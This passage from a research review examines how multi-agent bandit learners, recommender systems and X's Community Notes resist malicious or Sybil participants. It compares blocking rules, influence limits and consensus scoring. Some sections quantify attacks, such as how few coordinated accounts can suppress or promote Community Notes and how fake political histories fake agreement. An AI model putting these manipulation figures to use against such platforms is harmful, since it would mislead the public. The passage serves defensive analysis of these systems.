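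When the adversary can alter a fixed share of all rewards, Shi shows that no method of sharing can make regret grow more slowly than time. The agents then need some observations that the adversary can't alter, such as clicks confirmed to be real. Each agent can attach a summary of these verified observations to its recommendations, and the others can ignore any recommendation that its summary doesn't support well enough.

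Shi proves that enough verified observations make the final regret independent of Γ, but the number needed can be large. Some of the simulations use ten agents, 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, which gives 100,000 observations in total. If every inferior arm is at least 0.3 behind the best, the proof's threshold for 95 percent confidence is about 35,000 verified observations. If the smallest gap is 0.1, the threshold rises to more than 300,000, over three times the total. The method also assumes that all the agents are honest, since a Byzantine agent could invent its verified observations.

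## Resistance by judging the source: blocking, track records and agreement across groups

Trimming compares the reports that arrive together and ignores who sent them, so it treats an agent that has given bad advice a hundred times the same as one that has never been wrong. Honest agents could instead remember who has advised them well. This can protect them even when most of the others are malicious, which trimming can't do. But adversaries can exploit this method by making honest agents look unreliable, so that they stop trusting one another.

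### How one malicious agent cancels the gain

One malicious agent who recommends arms at random can cancel the whole long-run gain from Chawla and colleagues' procedure. The proof, by Vial and colleagues, depends on how UCB1 treats an arm that returns after a long absence.

Even late in a long run, an agent needs about as many tries as a lone learner to rule out an arm with a gap of Δ, a number proportional to $\ln T/\Delta^2$. So an inferior arm that is recommended just once can add as much regret as if the agent had kept it all along, and random recommendations eventually include every inferior arm.

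This can take a while. With 25 honest agents and 100 arms, an honest agent asking for advice has a 1 in 25 chance of reaching the malicious agent, which then has a 1 in 100 chance of naming any particular arm. In the simulations, agents ask after choices 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or about 3,160 times in ten million choices. The malicious agent would therefore recommend a given inferior arm to a given victim about 1.3 times on average. An adversary who can see the victim's records works faster by always recommending the inferior arm the victim has tried least.

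### Blocks that grow

In Vial and colleagues' method, honest agents temporarily block advisers who give bad advice. An honest agent adds a recommended arm to its set and plays until the next time it asks for advice. If it played some other arm more often during that period, it blocks the adviser. A block that starts at time $t$ lasts until about $t^2$, so an adviser blocked at time 10 can return at about 100. If it gives bad advice as soon as it returns, it is blocked until about 10,000, and if it does so again, until about 100 million.

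Each malicious agent therefore gets few chances to do harm, and the early ones cost little. An inferior arm that an agent drops at time t has cost it at most about $\ln t/\Delta$. If a malicious agent's bad arms drop out at times T, $T^{1/2}$, $T^{1/4}$ and so on, their total cost is roughly

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}\left(1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots\right)\le\frac{2\ln T}{\Delta}.$$

In the long run, then, a malicious agent does about as much damage as a fixed number of extra arms. With m malicious agents, each honest agent's regret is of order

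$$\left(m+\frac{K}{n}\right)\frac{\ln T}{\Delta}.$$

For 100 arms, 25 honest agents and 5 malicious ones, the factor in brackets is 5 + 4 = 9, compared with 100 for an agent learning alone. The exact theorem is less generous. With equal gaps and blocks that last until $t^2$, it gives 26 where a lone learner has 99, so the guaranteed improvement is nearly fourfold, not elevenfold. By the same formula, cooperation still has a slightly better long-run guarantee than learning alone with 29 malicious agents, although they outnumber the honest ones. Agents can survive this because they test advice against their own rewards and never need a majority to be right. (They do need a rough idea of how many of the others are honest, to decide how many arms each should explore permanently.)

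Vial and colleagues suspect that regret must grow in proportion to m. A malicious agent can behave perfectly until late in the run, and a rule strict enough to block it before then would also block honest agents.

### Why blocks start short

Honest agents also give bad advice at first, when they know only poor arms or have had bad luck with a good one. Even when their advice is right, the arm may do badly in the listener's first few tries. A listener that permanently blocked the only agent exploring the best arm might never hear of that arm.

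Short blocks of fixed length would cause the opposite problem, because malicious agents would keep coming back at a steady rate. Blocks that grow with time are short while everyone is still guessing and long once honest agents should know better. Vial and colleagues compare this to websites such as Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and then 365 days for successive violations. Their own rule, however, sets the length by when the offence happens and ignores how many came before, so an agent who first gives bad advice at time 10,000 is blocked until time 100 million.

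In simulations with 100 arms, 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, blocking cut regret to less than half that of the undefended procedure. These simulations are better evidence about practice than the theorem, because the theorem's bound includes a term for the time the best arm takes to spread. That term doesn't grow with T, but with a gap of 0.1 and the simulation's settings it is of order $400^8$, or nearly $10^{21}$ choices.

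### When honest agents block one another

The proof also assumes that every agent can contact every other, so the agent who explores the best arm can recommend it to the others directly once their early blocks have run out. In most networks the recommendation has to pass through intermediaries, any of whom may be blocked when it arrives. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, showed that an adversary can use good recommendations to exploit this.

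For example, in a version with six honest agents in a line, each can talk to the agents next to it and to the same malicious agent. The best arm always gives a reward of 1, two mediocre arms give about 0.93 and 0.87, and the other three give nothing. Agents 4, 5 and 6, at the right-hand end, start knowing only arms that give nothing.

The agents ask for advice at the end of each phase, and phase j ends at choice $j^2$. At phase 256, the malicious agent tells agent 5 about the arm with a reward of 0.87. Agent 5 then asks agent 4, who still knows only worthless arms and honestly recommends one. That arm is much worse than agent 5's new one, so agent 5 blocks agent 4 until phase $258^2$, or 66,564. At that point the malicious agent tells agent 6 about the arm with a reward of 0.93. Agent 5 has nothing as good to offer, so agent 6 blocks agent 5 until phase 4.4 billion, which ends at about choice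 $2\times10^{19}$. Until then, agent 6 can't learn of the best arm from the only honest agent it can reach. No agent ever blocks the malicious agent, because its advice is always at least as good as what its victims already have.

Each additional agent in the line roughly squares the delay, so the delay grows doubly exponentially, like $e^{e^{n/3}}$ for n agents. The agents choose at random whom to ask, so a delay this long occurs only when their choices happen to favor the adversary, but it is so long that even a small chance of it makes the average delay enormous.

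The repaired rule adds a second condition. An agent blocks an adviser only if the recommended arm gets few tries and the agent's own favourite arm hasn't changed for some time. Agent 5 had only just changed its favourite when it heard from agent 4, so under this rule it would have listened to agent 4 again.

This eventually stops honest agents from blocking one another. If an agent has had the same favourite arm for a long time, each honest neighbour will probably have asked it for advice and heard about that arm. The neighbour's own favourite should then be nearly as good or better, so when the neighbour recommends it, the agent will try it often enough not to block the neighbour. Malicious neighbours who recommend inferior arms can still be blocked.

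Under the new rule, the part of an agent's regret that grows with time is of order

$$\left(d_{\text{mal}}+\frac{K}{n}\right)\frac{\ln T}{\Delta},$$

where $d_{\text{mal}}$ counts only the malicious agents among its own neighbours. If a network has 50 malicious agents but only two of them can contact a particular honest agent, the factor for that agent is 2 + 4 = 6 in the earlier example. The honest agents must form a connected network among themselves, since malicious agents could otherwise cut some of them off. The guaranteed wait for the best arm also improves greatly. For the fully connected example, it falls from nearly $10^{21}$ choices to about a million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

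Vial and colleagues tested both rules on random networks of 25 honest and 10 malicious agents. When each possible link existed with probability one quarter, the old rule did worse against a well-informed adversary than no communication at all. The new rule did better than both no communication and no blocking at every density they tried. With every link present, the old rule was still slightly ahead, because nothing delayed the best arm and it blocked malicious agents sooner. (The new rule's settings in these tests were less cautious than the theorem requires.)

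Both rules count identities, so they protect agents only from adversaries who can't easily get new ones. Someone who opens a new account after each block can keep participating, and 30 such accounts would be enough to reduce the guarantee in the 25-agent example to that of an agent learning alone.

### Influence that has to be earned

Blocking lets newcomers influence a system until they do something wrong. A recommender system could instead give newcomers almost no influence at first and let them earn more. Resnick and Sami (2008) describe one such method, the influence limiter, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

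Suppose the system is predicting how much Ana will like a film, and another user's rating changes the prediction. If Ana later rates the film, the system can check whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It keeps a running balance for each user and limits their influence on the next film, so that the harm they could do never exceeds the good they have already done plus a small allowance, c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each account's allowance is 0.001. An account that has reduced prediction errors by 0.5 could later increase them by 0.501, leaving the system only 0.001 worse off than if the account had never existed.

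This deals with liars who first build a reputation, because they can use only the credit they have earned. It also defeats fake profiles that copy Ana's existing ratings, because they earn credit only for improving predictions before she gives her own rating. Repeating what the system already predicts earns no credit either.

The limit applies to the total over all items, though. A film studio could earn credit by rating a hundred other films honestly, then use it all to promote its own bad one. This is nearly harmless by the method's measure, and it may be for Ana too, if she watches all those films. Resnick and Sami also measure only each rating's immediate effect, and they leave to future work the problem of protecting against ratings that distort later predictions.

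This protection also makes the system ignore some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order $\log(n/c)$, and that in the worst case no method with the same protection can do better. Some loss is unavoidable because some fake accounts will build good records by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess at random whether Ana will like each film, about one will get the first ten right. With a million accounts, about one will get the first twenty right. The length of record needed to rule out luck therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes. If that number has no limit, no record is long enough, and a system safe from attack has to ignore everybody.

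The method also needs Ana to watch the film and rate it, so it can't help with claims that she never gets to check.

### Recovering what an agent saw

When agents share beliefs, those beliefs can be used to identify which agents are misleading the group. The latest beliefs alone may not be enough, because a malicious agent that listens to its neighbours may end up publishing much the same belief as they do. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024), in *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, recover the evidence each agent added by subtracting the part of its belief that came from other agents.

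In the model, each agent's published log odds are 90 percent a weighted average of what its neighbours (and usually the agent itself) published in the previous round, and 10 percent new evidence. Suppose an agent publishes log odds of 2.0 in favour of the picture being a bus, when that average was 2.5. The average contributes 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the new evidence must have contributed −0.25, which puts its log odds at −0.25 / 0.1 = −2.5. The agent still favours "bus", but the evidence it saw, or claims to have seen, points the other way. An observer who doesn't know who listens to whom can estimate the weights from how beliefs change over many rounds, and can average out chance errors in the evidence at the same time.

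In one experiment, each agent saw part of a picture and had to decide whether it showed a bus or a car. The agent at the centre of the network saw a car while the rest saw a bus. The network reached the right answer about 80 percent of the time, and the method identified the agent that saw a car with 99 percent accuracy. Shumovskaia and colleagues kept only the 72 of 100 test splits in which every agent's classifier was at least as good as chance, so the results may somewhat overstate performance.

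Two larger limitations are that the method needs a central observer who sees everyone's beliefs, and that it assumes malicious agents still follow the updating rule. The equation doesn't describe an agent that publishes whatever numbers it likes. The method also finds agents whose evidence differs, whatever the reason, so it would flag an honest camera that really was pointing at a car.

### Evidence from outside the messages

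An agent may also have evidence about its neighbours beyond the content of their messages. In a team of robots, for example, the physical properties of a radio signal can give clues about whether its sender is genuine. *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Cyberphysical Systems* (Nedich, 2026) describes how agents can use such clues to agree on a value.

Each clue is a number between 0 and 1 that averages above one half for honest neighbours and below one half for malicious ones. An agent subtracts one half from each of a neighbour's clues, adds up the results, and listens to that neighbour only while the total isn't negative. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of misjudging a given neighbour after k clues is at most $e^{-0.02k}$. This bound is 14 percent after 100 clues and about 1 in 22,000 after 500. It is best for agents to collect clues for a while before they start averaging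 values, because a false value included early can permanently shift the result.

In a simulation with 15 honest agents and 30 malicious ones, this method came close to the value that the honest agents would have reached alone, while the trimming rule of LeBlanc and colleagues never did. The method can handle any number of malicious agents, provided that the honest ones form a connected network. But it depends entirely on the clues, so an adversary who could make its own clues average above one half would gain trust with every round. The theory also assumes that the clues are independent over time, and that the network and the set of malicious agents stay fixed. Nedich lists all three as open problems.

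### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on agreement between opposing groups, since readers of a political post usually can't check it against their own rewards or analyse a radio signal. Users write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, because a simple vote would favour whichever side brought more accounts.

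The core of the system predicts user u's rating of note n as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate, $f_u$ is the user's position on a scale of opinion, $f_n$ is the note's position on the same scale, and $i_n$ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms. The system chooses these numbers to fit the ratings. A note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must also pass some further checks.

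Suppose users in two camps, at +0.5 and −0.5, would all rate an average note 0.5. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, a leaning of $f_n=1$ fully explains the ratings, so $i_n$ is zero no matter how many people are in the first camp. If both camps rate the note 1, no leaning can explain their agreement, so $i_n$ is 0.5.

The system is also cautious about notes with few ratings. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, it treats each note as if it had started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If k users rate a note, and their ratings average $\bar r$ above what the rest of the formula predicts, then

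$$i_n\approx\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}.$$

A note with an $\bar r$ of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, and these appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

The rule works best on subjects where the camps recognise the same facts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win agreement, whereas the published notes with the strongest leanings tend to contain political terms. It also found that 71 percent of notes lean towards their author's camp. A true note about a politician may fail simply because that politician's supporters sincerely dislike it.

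### How few accounts can suppress a note

A note stays hidden unless raters agree on it, so an adversary can hide a note just by preventing agreement. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 users. When about 20 percent of users coordinated to give low ratings to helpful notes with one political leaning, the system published none of those notes, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. If honest users were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political leaning, as few as 5 percent of users acting together could suppress nearly all the targeted notes.

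When users marked down every helpful note they saw, only about 12 percent of users had to do so to suppress all the helpful notes, even without coordinating. X's code checks track records by ignoring users whose ratings match the system's final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This worked while the bad users were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched those decisions and they appeared accurate. Bandit agents avoid this problem because they judge advice by rewards that the adviser can't alter, whereas Community Notes judges its raters by decisions they helped to make.

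An adversary who wants to change the status of one note has to outweigh only the people who rate that note. They don't need five percent of all the raters on X, which would be tens of thousands of accounts. Laprevotte used 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones to estimate how many accounts an attack on one note takes. The table shows the share of notes whose status changed.

| Accounts, at most | Published notes suppressed, established accounts | Published notes suppressed, new accounts | Pending notes promoted, established accounts | Pending notes promoted, new accounts |
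|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 13.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 69.1% | 18.3% | 32.1% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 84.9% | 66.5% | 69.5% |

One account could suppress a quarter of the notes because many published notes only just qualify. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the median published note has an $i_n$ of 0.416. If such a note has 57 ratings, the median for published notes, and someone who would normally give it 0.7 rates it 0, its score falls to 0.399 by the formula above, and X would take it down.

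These figures cover just the core of the system, and the reconstruction passed only about 60 percent of the notes that X's own core had published. X has other protections, including a check for groups of accounts that rate together. The table is good evidence that the core is fragile, but it probably overstates how easily an adversary could suppress notes on X today.

### Faking agreement

Promoting a bad note is harder, because the adversary needs support from both camps. But X infers a user's camp from their past ratings, which an adversary can choose. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as a person with a particular political position would. The system placed them across most of the political range. If such accounts all rated the same note helpful, it would look like agreement between opposing camps.

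Selvam and colleagues then examined real notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores. Up to 10.7 percent of these needed fewer than ten extra ratings to pass the threshold. A "not helpful" rating sometimes raised a note's score, which can happen because each rating changes the system's estimates of both the note's leaning and its helpfulness.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and they report that X has since deployed measures against this attack. They also studied only the core of the system, so the 10.7 percent figure isn't an estimate of what would succeed now. The underlying weakness is harder to remove, because a patient adversary can build a false political history as easily as a false reputation for accuracy.

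Laprevotte's proposal would make notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. It would also publish a note if, on eight measures, its ratings matched or exceeded those of five notes X had already published, and would still do so after one more strongly negative rating. With this rule, one established account could suppress 5.6 percent of notes instead of 24.4 percent, but five could promote 17.7 percent instead of 4.0 percent. Which risk matters more depends on whether a false note does more harm than a missing one.

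Choosing raters at random would make both attacks harder. X already shows some notes to randomly selected users, and Laprevotte used their ratings to check the quality of published notes. If only those ratings counted, an adversary with 1,000 of the roughly 1.5 million rating accounts would supply about one rating in 1,500, and most notes with 57 ratings would have none from the adversary. The adversary would need far more accounts to have much influence on any chosen note. But random users may know little about the subject, and waiting for enough of them to respond could delay notes that already tend to come too late.

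## Whether the worst-case model describes the three threats

Zhu and colleagues say in passing that Byzantine agents can represent attackers in computer networks, people who put offensive content into recommender systems, and manipulators of financial markets. They support this with one short example of each threat. If they are right, a single guarantee covers all three threats, from jammed phones to spoofed orders.

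### The argument for a single model

Zhu and colleagues' definition of a Byzantine agent suggests an argument that their guarantee covers all three threats, though they don't spell it out. Whatever an adversary does reaches an honest agent as a sequence of messages, with silence as a special case, and the guarantee holds for every possible sequence from up to f neighbours.

The worst-case model describes some attacks well. If an adversary jams all of an agent's links, the agent falls back on UCB1, so its regret stays within the bound for learning alone. The guarantee also covers a false rating from a neighbour, however the adversary chose it.

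The argument's weak point is its use of the word "message". An honest agent learns from its neighbours' reports and from the rewards it observes itself. If "message" means only a neighbour's report, many attacks don't arrive as messages. If it also includes the agent's own observations, every attack arrives as one, but the guarantee doesn't hold for every sequence, because the proof assumes that those observations are genuine. The argument therefore covers only attacks confined to neighbours' reports.

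### The three examples

In the computer network example, each agent is a device, and each arm is another device it could send a data packet to. The reward is 1 if the packet arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues say that Byzantine devices would model a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

Suppose node A delivers 95 percent of packets and node B delivers 80 percent. A Byzantine device might claim that A delivers only 30 percent, but an honest device can send packets to A and find that this is false. A real flood might cut A's delivery rate to 40 percent, and the honest device's own tests would then mislead it because most of them predate the flood. If it has already sent 10,000 packets to A, its average for A stays above 80 percent until it has sent another 3,750. By then it has lost 1,500 packets that B would have delivered.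 Its honest neighbours can't help much, since their averages are out of date too. The model rules this case out by assuming that each arm's average reward never changes.

Regret can also fail to reflect the damage from an attack. If a flood halves every node's delivery rate, a device that always picks the best node has zero regret, although it delivers half as many packets as before.

In the advertising example, firms share the click rates of their advertisements, and the Byzantine ones want to spread offensive or divisive content for reasons other than money. In the simulation, however, the adversarial firms only send false click rates, their motive is "malicious competition", and no firm posts any content. An outrageous advertisement might also attract many real clicks. Honest firms would then truthfully recommend it, and the algorithm would correctly learn to show it more often. The filter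 protects estimates of click rates, but this doesn't necessarily protect users from offensive content.

Fake ratings fit the model better than offensive content does, because a rating is a report about an arm. But the guarantee applies to learners who can try the arm many times themselves, which few restaurant customers do.

In the finance example, a national treasury chooses the interest rate on its bonds and observes the effect on inflation or another economic indicator. It shares its results with other treasuries, and a rival government sends false results. Nobody trades, and there is no price to manipulate. The model also assumes that a given interest rate has the same average effect in every country. Even if that were true, the treasury would learn far too slowly. With two possible rates and a gap of 0.1, the UCB1 bound allows it to pick the wrong rate for about the first 7,100 decisions,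 which would take nearly 600 years at one decision a month.

A spoofed order can change what honest traders pay, and other people then learn from those genuine trades. Honest agents in Zhu and colleagues' model, by contrast, can't pass on false information this way because they report only the rewards they received themselves.

The theorems don't depend on these examples, so flaws in the examples don't affect the proofs. But in each example, the paper replaces the attack with a false report, which is the part of the threat that the model already handles.

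### When the adversary changes the rewards

UCB1 is especially vulnerable to altered rewards because it rarely retries an arm that looks poor. If an adversary makes the best arm look 0.1 worse than another, UCB1 will try the best arm at most about 12,900 times on average over ten million choices. The adversary has to alter only the rewards from those tries to keep the agent on worse arms for the other 99.9 percent of its choices. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing earlier work, that an attack can make UCB's regret grow linearly with an amount of tampering that grows only with the logarithm of time.

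Hu and colleagues' own algorithm also has this weakness. In one of the tests where its regret grew almost linearly, ten agents made 500,000 choices in total, and the adversary had a corruption budget of only 1,500.

One reply is to use a different guarantee for altered rewards. With DeMABAR, corruption adds at most a term proportional to C/v to each agent's regret, where C is the corruption budget and v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood. This guarantee suits click fraud because a fake click is worth nothing to the advertiser, and Hu and colleagues calculate regret from the true rewards, which exclude fake clicks.

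The same formula gives the wrong answer for a flood. In the budgeted model, the "true" reward is the one the agent would have received without the attack. A device that kept sending packets to the flooded node A would get credit for delivering 95 percent of them, although only 40 percent arrived, so it could have no regret while losing most of its packets. A model of a flood must therefore treat the altered reward as the real one.

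*Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025) comes closer, since its adversary attacks the arms themselves and can choose different ones at each moment. In its model, an arm's average reward can also differ between players, as a radio channel's quality might for users in different places.

### Counting adversaries when identities are cheap

Zhu and colleagues concede that having to know f is a limitation, but note that most of the literature makes the same assumption. Knowing f is hardest where one adversary can create Sybil identities, which are many accounts or nodes that look independent.

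Suppose an agent has eight honest neighbours, sets f to 2, and is estimating an arm whose true average is 0.50, which for simplicity is also the average in every honest record. Two fake neighbours who report 0 have no effect, because the filter discards both reports. If a third joins, one false report survives and the agent's estimate falls to about 0.44, which would make the best arm look worse than a runner-up worth 0.45. With ten fakes, the estimate falls to 0.23.

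The agent loses the guarantee if it sets f too low, but a higher f makes it discard more honest reports. If it set f to 10 in the last case, it would have too few neighbours to trim and would ignore them all. That is safe, but no better than learning alone.

Shared training has the same problem. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains that Sybil identities gain influence because the usual rules weight participants by their number or by how much data they claim to have. The adversary it models can also vary the fake updates slightly so that they don't look alike. A few identities may be enough. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an experiment in which two Sybils made a shared model read handwritten 1s as 7s.

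One remedy is to admit only participants with verified identities. This is practical for a group of hospitals but much less so for a review site that invites strangers. It also wouldn't stop Amazon sellers who hire real shoppers, since each shopper would pass the check.

Another remedy is to make identities harder to create. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tests a system that anyone can join, where the usual guarantee for fewer than one-third Byzantine members doesn't apply because the membership isn't fixed. One of the defences it uses for comparison requires solving a puzzle that takes five seconds of computing for each new identity. An adversary could still create 1,000 identities on a single processor in less than an hour and a half.

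*OpenCLAW-Nexus* does better by giving more weight to participants with a record of useful contributions. But each newcomer still starts with a reputation of 0.5, and any fixed starting weight above zero adds up if one person can create as many accounts as they like. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter avoids this by shrinking each account's starting allowance as the number of accounts grows.

The neighbourhood limit therefore makes most sense in closed systems, such as a company's own servers, where an adversary has to break into a machine to gain another vote, and least sense on the open platforms where most injected content appears.

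### Honest agents with different tastes

Zhu and colleagues assume that each arm has the same average reward for every agent, so an honest diner with unusual tastes counts towards f. If enough honest agents have different tastes, the guarantee can fail even when nobody lies.

Suppose ten diners all share their ratings. A spicy restaurant is worth 0.8 to six of them and 0.3 to the other four. A plain restaurant is worth 0.5 to everybody. With f = 1, one of the four who dislike spicy food receives six reports of 0.8 and three of 0.3 about the spicy restaurant. The filter discards one report of each kind. Averaging the rest with the diner's own 0.3 gives 0.61, so the diner keeps choosing the spicy restaurant and loses 0.2 on every visit compared with the plain one. More visits don't help, because the diner's own record never gets more weight than a neighbour's, so the regret grows in proportion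 to time. A diner who ignored everybody would soon have switched to the plain restaurant.

Personalised methods relax this assumption. Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, observe that an agent with unusual data and an agent under attack have similar needs, since both should rely less on their neighbours. Their method gives each agent a setting λ, which runs from 0 (full cooperation) to 1 (learning alone). In a simplified version with a single number, the diner's estimate would be

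$$\lambda\times 0.3+(1-\lambda)\times 0.61.$$

With λ = 0.5 this is about 0.46, which is low enough for the diner to choose the plain restaurant.

The method doesn't need a dense network or a value for f. In simulations on a sparse network where over 10 percent of agents were malicious, it improved accuracy by up to 78 percent over a standard method with no defence. However, it dilutes false reports rather than discarding them, and it dilutes good advice by the same amount. Ballotta and colleagues suggest using it as a first defence while slower methods identify the adversaries.

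Agents could instead look for others like themselves. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models*, Xu (2025) divides agents into clusters that share the same average rewards. If the agents don't know the clusters in advance, they detect them. Regret then grows only logarithmically with time. This would suit the diners, but an adversary could join a cluster by copying its ratings, just as fake profiles copy the tastes of the users they want to mislead.

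Handling different tastes and Byzantine agents together is harder than handling either alone. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) reports that earlier guarantees for honest participants with different goals became weak when the network was large or sparsely connected. Personalised methods do relax the assumption of shared taste, but agents who use them give up some of the protection or some of the benefit of cooperation.

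### Adversaries who have to make it pay

In the worst-case model, a Byzantine agent knows everything and can attack without spending money. Real adversaries have to buy products, open accounts or risk bad trades, and most stop when the attack is no longer profitable. A defence designed for the worst case may therefore waste honest information. For example, with ten neighbours and f = 3, the trimmed mean discards six of the ten reports about every arm, even if all ten are honest.

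Defenders of the worst-case model can reply that their proofs assume nothing about attackers' motives, whereas a guarantee based on the current cost of attacks could fail when attacks become cheaper or when someone attacks out of spite.

But the guess about motives comes back when the designer chooses f. Suppose each identity costs c, and misleading an agent is worth G to the adversary. To defeat the filter, the adversary needs f + 1 identities, so the attack pays only if

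$$G>(f+1)\,c.$$

At $14 per identity, about what a fake Amazon review can cost, an attack worth $1,000 is unprofitable if f is at least 71. The agent would then need 214 neighbours to meet the 3f + 1 condition. If an identity takes only five seconds of computing to create, no practical value of f is high enough. The worst-case proof therefore needs to be read alongside the adversary's costs, which determine whether anyone will pay for the number of identities the proof says an attack needs.

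Aldawsari and Pournaras (2026), in *Optimization under attack*, show how differently a group can fare against adversaries with ordinary motives. They ran more than 110 million simulations of agents that each choose one plan from a list. In one task, 1,000 households each choose among ten schedules for using electricity, and the group wants total demand to be as even as possible. Each agent picks the plan that minimises

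$$(1-\beta)\,I+\beta D,$$

where I is the group's inefficiency and D is the discomfort from the agents' plans. Legitimate agents have a β of 0 and consider only the group. Adversaries have a β of up to 1, at which point they consider only comfort. They are selfish but not Byzantine, because they send no false reports and do harm only as a side effect.

The group usually coped well while fewer than 30 to 50 percent of agents were adversaries and β was below 0.8. In a task based on votes in a party leadership election, performance collapsed only when over 70 percent of voters were almost entirely selfish. Performance was more fragile in a task about sharing personal data, and in one version it collapsed with 50 percent adversaries and a β of only 0.3.

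These thresholds are less general than one might expect from the number of simulations, because about 93 percent of the runs used the election data. "Collapse" is also a relative term, since Aldawsari and Pournaras used a statistical method to sort the results into low, moderate and high inefficiency. The group stayed stable partly because legitimate agents accepted less convenient plans to make up for the selfish ones, so legitimate agents could be worse off even when the result for the group was good.

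The adversaries' position mattered as well as their number. The agents pass information up and down a tree, and an earlier version of the study, *Optimization under Attack* (Aldawsari and Pournaras, 2025), compared adversaries at the top with adversaries at the bottom. One completely selfish household at the top raised inefficiency to 272, while one at the bottom left it at 0.8. Inefficiency stayed low until about 200 of the 1,000 households at the bottom were selfish. A limit on the total number of adversaries would treat a household at the top the same as one at the bottom. Zhu and colleagues' limit is better here because it applies to each neighbourhood, so a well-placed adversary counts once for every agent it can reach.

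The simulations are only indirect evidence about shared learning, since the agents choose plans and don't have to discover which arms are good. But they show that a group may survive a selfish majority and still be badly hurt by one selfish agent in the wrong place, so a single number f can't describe both cases.

### Limiting a loss and recovering from it

All these guarantees limit how much honest agents lose while the assumptions hold. They provide little information about what happens after an attack breaks the assumptions, or how quickly the agents recover when it ends.

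In *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025) call a system robust if it withstands a range of problems that its designers planned for, and resilient if it can also recover from problems they didn't foresee. A network built to survive N failed nodes may be vulnerable when one more fails, and building it to survive the worst imaginable case would take an impractical amount of spare equipment. By these definitions, most bandit algorithms described as resilient are only robust.

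Some of them do recover well from false messages. Zhu and colleagues' agents don't build on their old estimates, so if ten Sybils mislead an agent for a day and then leave, its next estimate is unaffected. The agent doesn't get back the reward it lost that day.

Altered rewards are harder to recover from because they stay in the agent's own record. Hu and colleagues show that, with DeMABAR, the extra tries of poor arms caused by corruption in one epoch roughly halve with each later epoch.

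An agent could also recover faster by forgetting old rewards. If the device in the flood example used only its last 1,000 packets to node A, its average for A would fall below 80 percent after 273 packets instead of 3,750. It would lose about 109 packets that B would have delivered, instead of 1,500.

But forgetting makes the agent easier to deceive, because trimming gets stricter only while honest agents keep adding to their records. If every agent remembers only 1,000 tries, the typical error in an honest average can stay as high as 0.016, so a liar who shifts an estimate by 0.01 can pass the filter indefinitely.
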